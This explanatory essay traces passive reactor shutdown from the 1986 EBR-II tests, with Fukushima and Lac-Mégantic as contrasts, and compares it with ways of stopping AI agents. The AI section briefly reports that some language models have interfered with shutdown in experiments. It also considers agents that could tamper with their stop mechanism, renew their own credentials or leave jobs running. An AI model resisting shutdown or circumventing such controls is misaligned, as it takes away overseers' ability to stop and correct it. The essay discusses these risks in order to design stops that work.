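# Passive Shutdown Tests: From the EBR-II Reactor in 1986 to AI Systems

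## What it means for safety not to depend on a controller

In a passive shutdown test, engineers take a machine that could do harm if it kept running, switch off the equipment that normally stops it, deliberately cause the fault that equipment is meant to handle, and watch whether the machine stops anyway. The best-known tests took place in April 1986 at Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a small reactor in Idaho. A team twice cut off part of the cooling at full power with the automatic shutdown features disabled, and both times the reactor shut itself down, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002).

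Some AI systems now work unattended for hours, and in experiments some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. If engineers can build a reactor that stops without help from operators or emergency systems, can they build an AI system that stops without its own cooperation? Reactor engineers have argued for decades over what it means to say that a reactor can stop without help, and their vocabulary is a good place to begin.

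### Stopping a reactor

A reactor makes heat by fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms. The chain reaction holds steady when, on average, one neutron from each fission causes another fission. In American commercial plants, uranium pellets sit in sealed metal tubes, typically more than 200 tubes make up a bundle, and a couple of hundred bundles make up the core (US Office of Nuclear Energy, *Nuclear 101*, 2025). Water flows through the core as coolant and carries off the heat, which makes steam for a turbine. In these reactors, the water also slows the neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into the core slows the reaction and withdrawing them speeds it up.

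The control rods determine how much heat the core makes, and the coolant carries that heat away. Most reactor accidents result from a mismatch between heat production and heat removal.

The emergency remedy is a scram, or reactor trip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines it in its glossary entry *Scram* as the sudden shutting down of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods, either automatically or by an operator. For an automatic scram, a sensor has to register the fault, a logic circuit has to compare the reading with a limit, and the rods have to move. The NRC considers this system highly reliable, but it ranks the event in which the system fails, *Anticipated transient without scram (ATWS)*, among the "worst case" accidents.

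Even after a perfect scram, a reactor keeps producing heat, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. The control rods have no effect on this decay heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reprints a US Department of Energy handbook, puts it at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A reactor running at 1,000 megawatts would still produce about 70 megawatts just after the rods went in. BASE, the German nuclear waste safety office, gives a lower figure in *decay heat*, about 5% in the first seconds. The exact number depends on how long the reactor has run and at what power. With either figure, somebody or something has to keep removing tens of megawatts of heat from a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

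The Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011, described in the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), shows what can happen when cooling a reactor requires electrical power. All three operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, as designed. Outside power failed, but the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, and cooling was working normally when the tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake. The water knocked out generators, electrical panels and batteries. Cooling essentially stopped in Unit 1, and by early the next morning the fuel was already damaged, long after the chain reaction had ended. That afternoon hydrogen exploded in the reactor building.

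A stop is different from a safe end state, which is a condition after the stop in which no further harm develops even if nobody intervenes. Unit 1 had stopped but was still far from a safe end state.

### Active, passive and inherent safety

By the late 1980s, designers were describing new reactors as "passively" or "inherently" safe, often without defining the terms and sometimes with contradictory definitions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convened specialists in Västerås, Sweden, in 1988 to clarify these terms, and after three years of redrafting it published *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991). The IAEA's 2023 guide, *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, describes the 1991 report as still the most common reference for classifying passive systems. The 1991 report used a "sanity test" that ruled out any definition that would have let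 someone describe Three Mile Island or Chernobyl as inherently safe on the information available before their accidents.

An active safety system needs an outside input, such as electric power, a signal or a mechanical force. In practice, it works only if something senses a fault, decides what to do and acts. Passive safety relies on natural laws, material properties and energy already stored in the system, so it needs no power, signal or human action when a fault occurs. For example, water can circulate through a reactor core without a pump because hot water rises and cool water sinks.

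Inherent safety is a much stronger claim. It means that the designer has eliminated a hazard through the choice of material or basic concept. The IAEA's example is a plant that contains nothing combustible and is therefore inherently safe against fire. The agency equates this with absolute safety, meaning that no failure of any kind can undo it. The term therefore applies to one hazard at a time. To call a whole reactor inherently safe, a designer would have to eliminate its radioactive fission products and their decay heat, its capacity for a runaway rise in power, and every large release of energy from heat, pressure or chemical reaction. The agency concluded that "for practical power reactor sizes this appears to be impossible" and advised against using the phrase without qualification. Its 2023 document repeats the advice and also discourages "walk away safe", because the phrase could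 suggest that operators are free to walk away.

Very small reactors may come closer. *Whither Safety?* (2009), a set of Canadian course notes on nuceng.ca, makes this case for SLOWPOKE-2, a 20-kilowatt pool reactor. Negative reactivity feedback protects the reactor by slowing the chain reaction as the core heats up. This feedback is an inherent property of the fuel and coolant, so no device has to switch on. It can offset the largest disturbance that the design permits, and the pool and its surroundings can absorb the resulting heat indefinitely.

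In larger reactors, the same property, negative feedback, may not shut the reactor down. According to the course notes, if a control rod slides out by mistake, the power may instead climb and level off at a higher value, where the hotter fuel cancels the effect of the missing rod. Something must still carry the heat away. A passive shutdown can also reverse. When an ordinary water-cooled reactor loses its water, the chain reaction stops because there is no water to slow the neutrons. Pumping plain water back in to cool the fuel may restart the reaction, so the emergency water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons.

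Passivity also comes in degrees. The IAEA reasoned that any safety device needs a trigger to change from its normal state to its safe one, a force to drive the change and a means of staying in the safe state. A device is passive to the extent that it contains all three itself. In category A, the most passive on the agency's scale, nothing moves. The metal tube around the fuel is an example. Category B allows moving fluids, and category C allows moving mechanical parts, such as a spring-loaded relief valve. Category D allows an outside signal to start the process, as long as stored energy then drives it. A scram in which control rods fall under gravity can qualify for category D. But such a scram is active if the criterion is whether shutdown depends on detecting the fault, because the rods stay up until the control logic releases them.

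The agency stresses that passivity is not the same as reliability, and that active controls can be more precise. Passive devices can still break, corrode or jam, and they remain open to "willful human interference". They may also work only for a limited time. For example, cooling from an elevated water tank lasts until the tank is empty. Engineers call the time a plant stays safe without action by its staff the grace period. For a loss of feedwater, nuceng.ca gives a grace period of about 30 minutes in the first Canadian CANDU power reactors and three days in the later CANDU 9 design.

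### The train brake

A train's automatic air brake illustrates these distinctions. A pipe of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each car carries its own small reservoir of air. The brakes stay off while the pressure in the pipe holds. When it drops, a valve on each car lets air from the reservoir push the brakes on. The driver can command this by lowering the pressure. If a coupling breaks and the hose tears apart, the pressure also falls, and both halves of the train brake using air already stored on board, without anyone having to notice the break or decide to stop. On the IAEA's scale, the brake would be a category C device, which is passive with moving parts.

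Such a brake is also fail-safe, meaning that a failure leads directly to a safe condition. People often forget the IAEA's condition that the term is meaningful only with respect to a stated failure. The automatic brake is fail-safe against a torn hose but not against an empty reservoir, and its valves may not respond to a leak that is slow enough.

Unlike a train's automatic brake, which sets when it loses air, the locomotives' separate "independent" air brake releases. *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, by Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB), describes how this led to the Lac-Mégantic derailment of July 2013. It says a locomotive engineer parked a train on a slope for the night, set hand brakes on the locomotives and one other car, and released the automatic brake. The engineer left the independent brake on, with one engine idling to maintain its air supply. When that engine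 caught fire, firefighters followed the correct procedure and put out the fire by cutting off the fuel. But with no engine running, the air slowly leaked away and the force holding the train weakened. At about one in the morning, the train began to roll towards the town, 7.2 miles away, and it derailed about fifteen minutes later.

Unit 1 at Fukushima had an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor without a pump by condensing its steam in a tank of water. A control circuit was meant to close the condenser's valves if it detected a broken pipe. The designers had made the circuit fail-safe, so it gave the same output when it lost power as when it detected a break. The National Research Council found that when the tsunami cut the power, this logic most likely shut off the cooling just when the reactor needed it. Control room operators took about three hours to be sure that the condenser was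 not working.

### Three ways to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, which is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A simple chatbot sends the model's output to a reader, while an agent sends some of it to other software that carries it out as commands, such as opening a file, sending an email or starting a program. The result goes back to the model, which produces the next command, and the loop repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it. To keep running, an agent needs electricity, computer chips and usually a network connection. It also needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give it access to other services.

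Suppose an AI agent is answering a company's email. The simplest way to stop it is for an employee to type "stop", after which the agent sends nothing further. This is a cooperative stop, one that happens because the AI system complies with a request or does not interfere. A red button on a screen also produces a cooperative stop if the button only passes a message to the agent, or if the agent can rewrite the program behind the button.

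A commanded stop comes from outside the agent. For example, a monitoring program detects that the agent has sent 400 emails in a minute and ends the agent's process on the server. This doesn't require the agent's agreement, but a person or program has to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and act, as in an automatic scram. If any of these steps fails, the agent keeps running.

Now suppose that the agent's key to the mail server expires every hour unless an employee renews it. One evening nobody does, and the next email fails to go out. This is a passive stop because the agent loses something it needs without anyone having to suspect a fault or send it a command. The mail server must still keep correct time and refuse an expired key, so the arrangement is less passive than the equivalent of category A. It also stops only email, and an agent that holds a second key or can renew the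 first one itself has not stopped.

None of these stops determines what happens afterwards. An agent may have sent customers half of a set of instructions, or scheduled programs on other machines that will start overnight without it. These leftovers are roughly comparable to decay heat in a reactor, and stopping the agent without dealing with them does not bring the system to a safe end state.

The cooperative stop has no counterpart in a reactor, because uranium cannot comply with a request or resist one. When the IAEA's specialists listed deliberate interference among the things that can defeat a passive device, they had a person in mind. An AI agent might itself interfere with the device that is supposed to stop it.

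It is hard for a test to show that an AI system will stop safely whatever the system does, because any test and its supporting analysis cover only a limited range of conditions. Engineers can extend the results of a reactor test somewhat beyond the conditions they staged, because known physics connects one temperature or flow rate to the next. No comparable theory predicts what a language model will do in a situation that nobody has tried. A passive stop might avoid this problem if it did not depend on the model's behaviour, but a test would have to establish that independence. The analogy between reactors and AI systems also has to be tested. It holds only where an AI system needs something it cannot supply for itself, and where withdrawing the supply does no harm of its own.

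## EBR-II: two accidents staged at full power in April 1986

Argonne National Laboratory ran EBR-II as a small working power station from 1964 to 1994. At its design rating, the core produced 62.5 megawatts of heat, from which the turbine generated about 20 megawatts of electricity. Staff used the reactor first for work on fuel recycling and then for irradiating experimental fuels. *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* (Sumner and Wei, 2012) dates the passive safety experiments to the reactor's last fifteen years. On 3 April 1986, about 60 visitors, including 13 foreign specialists in this type of reactor, watched staff remove the core's cooling in two different ways, according to *Demonstration of passive safety features in EBR-II*.

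### The plant

EBR-II was a fast reactor, meaning that nothing in the core slowed the neutrons much before they caused fission. Its coolant was liquid sodium, a metal that carries heat well. The core, the two main pumps and a heat exchanger sat in one tank, submerged in about 340 cubic metres of sodium at 371°C. The pumps drew sodium from this pool and pushed it through the core, where it warmed by about 100°C. The sodium then flowed through a pipe to the heat exchanger, transferred its heat to a secondary loop of sodium and returned to the pool. The secondary loop carried the heat to the steam generators.

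Cooling could therefore fail in two places. In a loss of flow, sodium stops moving through the core, and the fuel overheats even though the pool around it is still cool. In a loss of heat sink, the main pumps keep running but heat can't leave the pool, so the whole pool warms up.

If every pump stopped, natural circulation would still move some sodium, because the heat exchanger stood about 5.5 metres above the core. A small auxiliary pump with its own battery could assist this circulation.

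The fuel was a uranium alloy in pins 3.3 millimetres thick. Each pin had steel cladding, with a thin layer of sodium between the alloy and the steel, and a regular fuel assembly held 91 pins. The alloy conducts heat well, unlike the uranium oxide ceramic used in most power reactors, so the inside of an EBR-II pin ran only a little hotter than the sodium around it. The tests depended heavily on this small temperature difference. EBR-II's control rods were also unusual because they carried fuel, which a scram dropped out of the core.

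One fuel assembly, XX09, held 28 thermocouples and two flowmeters. It directly measured sodium temperature near the top of the core, and staff used it both to collect data and to protect the reactor during the tests.

### Working up to full power

*Experimental and Analytical Study of Loss-of-Flow Transients in EBR-II* (Chang, Mohr and colleagues, 1985) describes a shutdown programme of about 50 tests in five groups. The programme grew out of experiments in the 1970s. Staff had cut one of those experiments short because thermocouples at the core outlet measured more than the maximum acceptable temperature, although the temperature inside the core had already peaked.

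In June 1984 the team ran the tests that included a scram. On 20 June they scrammed the reactor from full power and at the same time cut the electricity to every sodium pump, including the auxiliary one. Both main pumps stopped within about 50 seconds, and from then on only natural circulation cooled the core. Sumner and Wei estimate that total power fell from 57.3 megawatts to 11.4 within one second and to 0.7 after fifteen minutes, by which time nearly all of it was decay heat. Core temperatures rose briefly, then fell. So before anyone ran a test without a scram, the team had good evidence that the reactor could remove its decay heat without pumps.

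The same campaign included much gentler tests. Staff changed the flow of sodium, or its temperature as it entered the core, and recorded how the power responded. They used the results to check NATDEMO, a computer model of the whole plant. A companion program, HOTCHAN, calculated the temperatures inside individual assemblies. Before each later test, the analysts issued a prediction, which they compared with the measurements before going on to the next test.

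In eight earlier tests that began with the reactor already shut down, Chang and colleagues found that the predictions agreed well with measurements up to the peak temperature, but the real core then ran hotter than predicted. The model overestimated sodium flow after the pumps had stopped, and the analysts tried several explanations without finding the cause. The error mattered less than it might have for the later tests, because the peak temperature is what threatens the fuel.

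The team next tested loss of flow without a scram, running the first six tests in May 1985 at 16.7% power. They chose low power to keep temperatures well below the point where fuel and cladding react with each other, according to *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II*. The tests still started with a hot core, because staff had also reduced the flow to 19%. Sodium warms in proportion to power divided by flow, so its temperature rise was almost 90% of the normal full-power rise.

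Thirteen more tests followed at 50% power and above. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden et al., 1987) lists all nineteen tests, numbered 27 to 45. The table shows seven of them, with the peak cladding temperature analysts predicted for the hottest fuel after allowing for uncertainties.

| Test | Starting power | Time for main pumps to stop | Auxiliary pump | Predicted peak cladding temperature |
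|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 16.7% | 85 s | on | 618°C |
| 31 | 16.7% | 19 s | on | 657°C |
| 37 | 100% | 600 s | off | 604°C |
| 39 | 100% | 300 s | off | 672°C |
| 43 | 70% | 95 s | on battery | 713°C |
| 44 | 90% | 95 s | on battery | 774°C |
| 45 | 100% | 95 s | on battery | 802°C |

The time the pumps took to run down mattered as much as the starting power. Tests 28 and 31 differed only in rundown time, and the faster rundown added 39°C to the predicted peak temperature. A ten-minute rundown at full power gave a lower peak than some of the tests at one-sixth of that power.

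Each main pump drew its current from its own motor-generator, a heavy spinning machine that keeps producing electricity for a while after its supply fails. In an ordinary blackout, the pumps took about a minute to stop. For the new tests, Argonne upgraded the controllers to keep each generator connected until its pump stopped, which lengthened the rundown to between 95 and 100 seconds. The new controllers could also imitate the much longer rundowns that heavier machinery might give a future plant. Planchon and colleagues acknowledge that the team could not have run the tests with the old controllers.

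It was not obvious beforehand that EBR-II could survive a blackout from full power. *Effect of primary pump coastdown on unprotected loss-of-flow transients in EBR-II*, written before the 1985 tests, lists as one purpose of those tests checking predictions of the highest power at which the reactor could survive a total loss of electricity with no scram.

### Raising the fuel limit

The predicted temperatures for tests 44 and 45 were above the normal limit of 715°C. At about that temperature, the uranium alloy and the steel cladding begin to form a eutectic, a mixture that melts at a lower temperature than either metal alone. The mixture can then eat into the cladding from inside.

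That takes time, and the peak in these tests would be short. Argonne therefore replaced the single temperature with a rule about how long the cladding could stay at each temperature. It based the rule on furnace tests of the same type of fuel, then checked it inside EBR-II by holding an especially hot assembly, XY-22, at a constant high temperature until a pin failed. The cladding split in the space above the fuel where gas collects, and the gas escaped without doing further damage. The test showed that the rule was somewhat cautious, so the team expected that tests 44 and 45 would not break any fuel or shorten its planned life.

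The laboratory had deliberately run the fuel to failure before it raised a safety limit for the tests, and staff examined the fuel again afterward. These checks matter because raising a safety limit in order to run a test invites suspicion.

### The loss-of-flow test

The run that visitors saw on 3 April was SHRT-45R. It began at 60.0 megawatts, the plant's normal full power at the time but 96% of its design rating. That may be why Planchon and colleagues give the starting power of test 45 as 100% in one place and 95% in another.

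With the reactor running steadily, staff first switched off the motors that move the control rods, so that no rod could move by mistake during the test. They disconnected the auxiliary pump from the mains, which left it running on its battery. They then turned on a special scram based on temperatures in XX09, which bypassed the normal scrams for loss of flow. Finally, they opened a 2,400-volt breaker, which cut power to the main pumps and the secondary pump at the same time, as would happen in a station blackout, when a plant loses all its ordinary electricity.

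The pumps slowed to half speed in about seven seconds and to 13% of their original speed in 36 seconds. One stopped at about 90 seconds and the other at about 98. Fission power started to fall as soon as the core warmed, but at first the flow fell faster, so the sodium got hotter. Core temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped well below that peak, according to Chang, Mohr and colleagues in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*. Power declined steadily towards zero throughout. Nobody intervened and no automatic system acted until the test was over, when operators scrammed the reactor.

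The hottest cladding reached about 800°C. Analysts inferred this figure from sodium temperatures near the top of XX09 rather than measuring it directly, according to *LMR Design to Facilitate Control* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1989). The sodium temperatures agreed well with the prediction, which is good evidence that the calculation was sound, but the cladding figure still comes partly from the model.

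The April loss-of-flow test repeated one run in February. The 1989 paper records both as tests without scram from full power, with the pumps running down in about 100 seconds, and the "R" in SHRT-45R presumably stands for "repeat". Between the two tests, staff replaced only the fuel that had reached its permitted burnup, so much of the core went through the same accident twice. Later analysis and examination found no perceptible damage to the fuel from either test. The operators had already seen the test work before the visitors watched it in April, which makes the occasion less dramatic than popular accounts suggest. The evidence is also better, because the result did not rest on a single run.

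### The loss-of-heat-sink test

After the first test, staff brought the reactor back to full power. This time they left the main pumps running and turned off the electromagnetic pump in the secondary loop. Because warm sodium would have kept circulating on its own, they also reversed the pump's voltage to push against it. The flow fell below 1% of normal in about three minutes, according to *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant*. This closed the main route for heat to leave the pool.

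EBR-II also had two shutdown coolers, which could pass heat from the pool to the outside air. Their dampers normally opened automatically when the pool became too warm. Staff blocked this automatic opening so that the coolers could not help cool the reactor.

The hot sodium returning from the core could no longer shed its heat, so the temperature at the core inlet rose. Fission power fell as the inlet warmed, and was close to zero once the inlet temperature had risen by about 42°C (45°C according to Chang and colleagues). The top of the core never got hotter than it had been at full power, because the sodium entered warmer but picked up so much less heat in the core that it left no hotter than before.

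Everything happened slowly partly because the pool was so large. Assuming typical values for sodium's density and heat capacity, warming the pool's 340 cubic metres by 1°C takes about 370 megajoules. Even at its full power of 60 megawatts, the core would need about six seconds to supply that heat, and more than four minutes to warm the pool by 42°C.

Decay heat remained, and even at 1% of full power it would have warmed a perfectly insulated pool by about 6°C an hour. That leaves staff plenty of time to restore cooling, but the reactor reaches a safe end state only when something removes the heat. In ordinary operation, the shutdown coolers were available to remove it.

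### Why the power fell

Both results occur because the core's materials expand as they get hotter. The fuel and steel spread out and the sodium becomes less dense, so more neutrons escape from the core without causing another fission. *The Experimental Breeder Reactor II Inherent Shutdown and Heat Removal Tests*, an earlier account of the programme by Planchon, Singer and colleagues (1985), attributes about a quarter of the feedback between zero and full power to expansion of the fuel, half to sodium and steel, and a quarter to the control rods. The metal plate that supports the core also expands when the incoming sodium is warmer.

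Reactivity, written ρ, measures how far the chain reaction is from holding steady. Power is constant when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. Engineers often measure reactivity in dollars. At one dollar, the reaction could sustain itself without the small share of neutrons that fission fragments release late, and power could climb too fast for any ordinary control. The amounts in these tests were well under a dollar.

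For slow changes, with the rods standing still, the EBR-II engineers used a simple equation:

δρ = A·δP + B·δ(P/F) + C·δT

Here δ means "the change in", P and F are power and flow as fractions of their full values, and T is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. A is the coefficient for feedback that depends on power alone, mainly through how much hotter the fuel is than the sodium around it. B is the coefficient for feedback that depends on power divided by flow, which determines how much the sodium warms as it passes through the core. C is the coefficient for the effect of inlet temperature. In EBR-II all three were negative, so an increase in power, in the ratio of power to flow, or in inlet temperature pushed the power down. The engineers usually quote the coefficients without their minus signs.

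The loss-of-heat-sink test is the easiest to work through. The main pumps keep running, so F stays at 1, and P and P/F both drop from 1 to 0. As the power falls, the fuel and the core cool relative to the incoming sodium, which gives back A + B of reactivity, or about 0.30$. The inlet has to warm enough to cancel it. C is about 0.007$ per °C, so:

0.30$ ÷ 0.007$ per °C ≈ 43°C

The test gave a rise of 42 to 45°C. The 1987 paper prints C as 0.0022$ per °C, which would give a rise of about 136°C in this calculation. That value is wrong because it comes from dividing the paper's correct Fahrenheit figure, 0.004$ per °F, by 1.8 instead of multiplying.

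The agreement is only a partial check on the equation, because the engineers had used data from the loss-of-heat-sink tests, among others, to choose 0.007$. A test in November 1987 provides a better check. With the control-rod motors off, staff raised the inlet temperature from 363°C to 383°C in steps. Using the 1989 paper's value of 0.28$ for A + B, the equation gives a power drop of 20 × 0.007 ÷ 0.28, or half of full power. Power fell from 96% to about 50%.

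In the loss-of-flow test the inlet temperature hardly matters at first, because the pool is so large. Setting δT to zero, and starting from full power and full flow, the equation says that the reactor comes to balance when

P/F = (1 + A/B) ÷ (1 + (A/B)·F)

The engineers estimated A/B at between 0.1 and 0.25, so P/F settles between 1.1 and 1.25 as the flow approaches zero. Each kilogram of sodium then gains 10 to 25% more heat than in normal running, and its temperature rises by 110 to 125°C instead of the usual 100°C. If the flow settled at 5% of normal, the core would balance at about 6% of full power. Decay heat supplies most of that power in the first minutes, so fission adds very little.

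Metal fuel made such a difference because it kept A small. Oxide fuel conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter than its coolant, so it cools a great deal when power falls. Cooler uranium captures fewer neutrons without splitting, which strengthens the chain reaction and makes A larger. If A were equal to B, P/F would rise towards 2, and the sodium would gain twice its normal heat before the reactor settled. Planchon and colleagues concluded in 1987 that a core of uranium oxide would respond much less favourably to both accidents. They expected larger metal-fuelled reactors to behave like EBR-II, but they based this on analysis.

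The equation describes the state in which the reactor settles, but not the peak temperature it reaches first. The core has to heat up before it can expand, so if the flow stops within a few seconds, the sodium temperature far overshoots its final value before the feedback reduces the power enough. If the pumps run down slowly, power has time to fall with the flow.

### What staff had bypassed

Popular accounts say the reactor's protection was switched off. Idaho National Laboratory's *Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* says operators "took the EBR-II shutdown systems out of service", and Argonne's own 2002 account, used at the start of the previous section, says the automatic shutdown features were disabled. Even Sumner and Wei write in their summary that staff disabled the plant protection system, though their detailed description is more careful.

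For the loss-of-flow test, the team bypassed only the scrams that would normally respond to a loss of flow, which were triggered by low flow or by high temperature at the fuel assembly outlets. They replaced these with the XX09 scram, which took four temperature readings from inside the core and would drop the rods if any two passed a set limit. A single key switch turned it on and bypassed the normal scrams. The engineers designed the XX09 scram to the same standard as the reactor's regular safety equipment. Cutting power to the rod motors did not affect it, because the rods could still fall.

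The loss-of-flow tests that imitated a blackout had another backup. A computer compared the speed of the pumps with the planned rundown and would have dropped a control rod if they slowed too quickly. This was meant to limit damage to the fuel so that the team could repeat the test if a pump malfunctioned. The team did not count it as proper safety equipment.

The loss-of-heat-sink test required no scram bypass. Temperatures at the top of the core fell from the start, so they did not trigger the ordinary scrams, which stayed in service.

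The main result still holds because the scrams were armed but did not trigger while the power fell, so feedback caused the drop. Engineers testing a passive stop for an AI agent could likewise keep an outside cutoff armed, provided they could confirm from their records that it had not triggered.

The pump controllers are a more serious qualification, because they did take part. They held back some of the energy in the spinning generators at the start and fed it to the pumps towards the end, through a clutch that kept its own power supply. The energy was already stored in the machinery, as a passive device requires, but powered controllers determined when it was released. Planchon and colleagues also found that if the pumps had stopped rapidly in one of the higher-power tests, feedback alone would not have kept temperatures within limits, and the reactor would have needed the XX09 scram. EBR-II's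 passive survival of a loss of flow from full power therefore depended on the flow falling slowly enough.

The auxiliary pump was also running on its battery in April. The team tested a complete loss of pumping at full power, with that pump off too, but only with main-pump rundowns of 300 seconds or more. They tried the 95-second rundown without the auxiliary pump only at half power.

### The claim that a test can prove inherent safety

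Critics had objected that nobody could prove inherent safety directly, since a test severe enough to be convincing might wreck the reactor. Planchon and colleagues answered in 1987 that the EBR-II tests had now proved it directly, and that designers could prove passive shutdown by test in new plants. They added that small disturbances, together with simple calculations, had very reliably predicted the results of the full-power tests, so testing of a new reactor could start with those.

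They have a strong case against the fear of damage. The team began at low power, compared each result with a prediction, and went further only when they understood any difference. Shortly before the final tests, they measured the feedback again in the current core to check that the model's coefficients still held. The argument from small disturbances is also reasonable, because the same expansion of metal governs the response to small and large rises in temperature. It would fail if the reactor got hot enough for something new to happen, such as the sodium boiling or the cladding failing. The tests stayed below those temperatures, so they are evidence about the range that the reactor went through.

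The word "inherent" overstates what the tests showed. In the IAEA's later terms, EBR-II had inherent properties that could shut it down passively, but its decay heat and its sodium, which burns in air, remained hazards. The 1987 abstract, which is more exact than the conclusion, credits "the tests plus supporting analysis" with showing that passive shutdown is feasible for undercooling accidents (a loss of flow or of heat sink) in metal-fuelled reactors of this type. Accidents that begin with a rise in power, such as a control rod moving the wrong way, were still to be tested. *30th Anniversary of the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II Heat Removal Tests* (Kotek, 2016) goes well beyond this by saying the tests proved that reactors can be "virtually immune" to an accident like Chernobyl, which was a runaway rise in power.

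Argonne designed the tests, ran them and wrote most of the accounts, while also developing a commercial reactor based on the same principles. From 2012 to 2016, the IAEA ran a project in which outside groups checked their own computer models against measurements from the June 1984 test and SHRT-45R, according to *EBR-II Passive Safety Demonstration Tests Benchmark Analyses* (2017).

Planchon and colleagues also suggested that feedback could become the preferred protection against expected equipment failures, with a much simpler scram system as backup. An unplanned event on 25 March 1987 showed how this might work. One of EBR-II's main pumps began to slow, probably because sodium oxide had collected around a seal, and the low-flow trip scrammed the reactor. About 13 minutes after the trouble began, the pump started to recover by itself.

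Analysts later simulated the event without the scram. If the secondary loop had kept the core's inlet temperature constant, power would have fallen with the flow and the core would have stayed well within its limits. If the secondary flow had stayed fixed instead, it would have removed too much heat from the pool. After about seven minutes, cooler sodium would have reached the core, and the feedback that had been lowering the power would have started to raise it.

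## Rod withdrawal and Chernobyl: when controls or physics work against a shutdown

In the simulated pump failure of March 1987, keeping the secondary flow fixed was enough to make the feedback raise the power instead of lowering it. Passive shutdown at EBR-II depended on two conditions. Overheating had to weaken the chain reaction, and the control system had to be unable to strengthen it by more. The April 1986 tests met the second condition partly because staff had switched off the rod motors. Neither condition held at Chernobyl 23 days later.

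### A control rod against the feedback

By 1989 EBR-II had survived a loss of flow and a loss of heat sink without a scram. Its engineers still had to deal with overpower accidents, in which the reactor makes too much heat. Planchon and colleagues listed three ways for one to start: the main pumps speed up, the turbine suddenly draws more heat, or a control rod runs to the end of its travel. EBR-II's control rods contained fuel, so power rose when a rod moved into the core, whereas in most reactors it rises when a rod is withdrawn.

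Feedback resists the rise in power during an uncontrolled rod withdrawal, and the power eventually levels off. If flow and inlet temperature stay constant, then by the feedback equation the rise, as a fraction of full power, is the added reactivity divided by about 0.28$. The engineers found that from full power they could add only about half that much reactivity before the fuel exceeded its approved temperature limits. By the same equation, that addition would bring the reactor to a steady level of about 150% of full power.

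Half of 0.28$, or 0.14$, is only about one fifth of the reactivity a single control rod could add, so a whole rod was worth roughly 0.7$. By the same arithmetic, adding all of it would bring the reactor to 350% of full power. The equation isn't reliable at that power, but fuel damage would begin long before the reactor reached it.

A control rod can do harm even when no part of its drive has failed. *Installation of Automatic Control at Experimental Breeder Reactor II* (Larson, Booty and colleagues, 1985) describes a computer-controlled drive that staff fitted to one rod for experiments with planned changes in power. It could raise power by up to 4 megawatts per second, lower it or hold it constant. Holding power constant is the wrong response to a loss of flow. The core warms and feedback lowers the power, but the drive responds to the drop by pushing fuel back in. At half the normal flow,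 the drive would need to add only about 0.24$, roughly a third of the rod's worth, to hold full power, and the sodium would heat up by twice as much as normal.

Staff cut power to the rod motors before the loss-of-flow tests because Planchon and colleagues had calculated that withdrawing a rod could "easily overpower" the feedback during a test. The trips that normally guard against rod withdrawal, on high power and high outlet temperature, would not have protected a reactor already at low power and low flow. Power could increase several times over before reaching a trip set for full-power operation, and with little sodium flowing, the fuel may overheat first. The special XX09 scram could have shut the reactor down, but the team chose to make the fault impossible as well, which simplified the test.

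### Limiting what the rods can do

A working power station can't leave its rod motors off permanently unless it has another way to change its power and make up for the fuel it consumes. Chang and colleagues' "obvious solution" was to give the rods so little reactivity that they could not raise power to an unsafe level.

Planchon and colleagues later put this limit at four cents (0.04$) above what full power requires, a tight limit equal to about one eighteenth of a normal rod's worth. Their evidence was a simulation of a loss of flow without scram in the hottest assembly the rules allowed, using EBR-II's new Mark III fuel. They simulated one case with the automatic drive off and another with the drive adding the full four cents to counter the fall in power. In both cases the sodium stayed below boiling and the cladding survived.

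The limit makes the reactor harder to operate. During one ten-hour test in 1987, fuel use lowered the reactor's final power by about 3%, which corresponds to a little under one cent of reactivity. A four-cent allowance would cover daily fuel use and small changes in power, but staff would have to reset it regularly and could make a mistake each time. Even so, a physical limit on the rod is better protection than an instruction to the drive, because it still holds when the drive's software is wrong. The same argument favours limits on an AI agent's permissions over instructions about how to use them.

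In the five November 1987 tests, staff explored how to run the plant without moving the control rods. They changed power by adjusting the flow and temperature of the sodium, according to *Demonstration of EBR-II power maneuvers without control rod movement*. One test started at 96% power and 110% flow. A computer slowed the main pumps in steps, reducing flow by 1% of full flow per minute to less than half of full flow, and then sped them up again. Power fell and rose with the flow, and the power-to-flow ratio stayed below its normal value throughout. The controllers had to keep the inlet temperature steady, because each degree of change moved the power by about 2.7%.

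A second method used the turbine to control the reactor's power. Operators raised the electrical demand on the generator from 9.7 to 17.7 megawatts, and the valve admitting steam to the turbine opened. Steam pressure began to fall, so a controller sped up the secondary pump to restore it. This drew more heat from the pool, so cooler sodium entered the core and the fission power rose to meet the demand. The secondary pump reached its maximum capacity just before the reactor got to the planned final power.

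These slow, deliberate manoeuvres show that EBR-II could work over a wide range of power without moving its rods, but not that it could tolerate a failed controller. When the pumps control the power instead of the rods, a pump fault can have the same effect as an unwanted rod withdrawal. A secondary pump that runs away to full speed cools the pool, which raises the power. In 1987 Chang and colleagues considered this the worst of the controller failures they had examined. At low power and flow it could overheat the core if the outlet temperature trip also failed, although they thought this combination was very unlikely and would develop slowly enough for operators to step in. For the normal operating arrangement, Planchon and colleagues predicted in 1989 that the limited capacity of the pump and piping would hold the power rise to about 25%. They predicted a rise of about 10% if the turbine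 valve stuck wide open.

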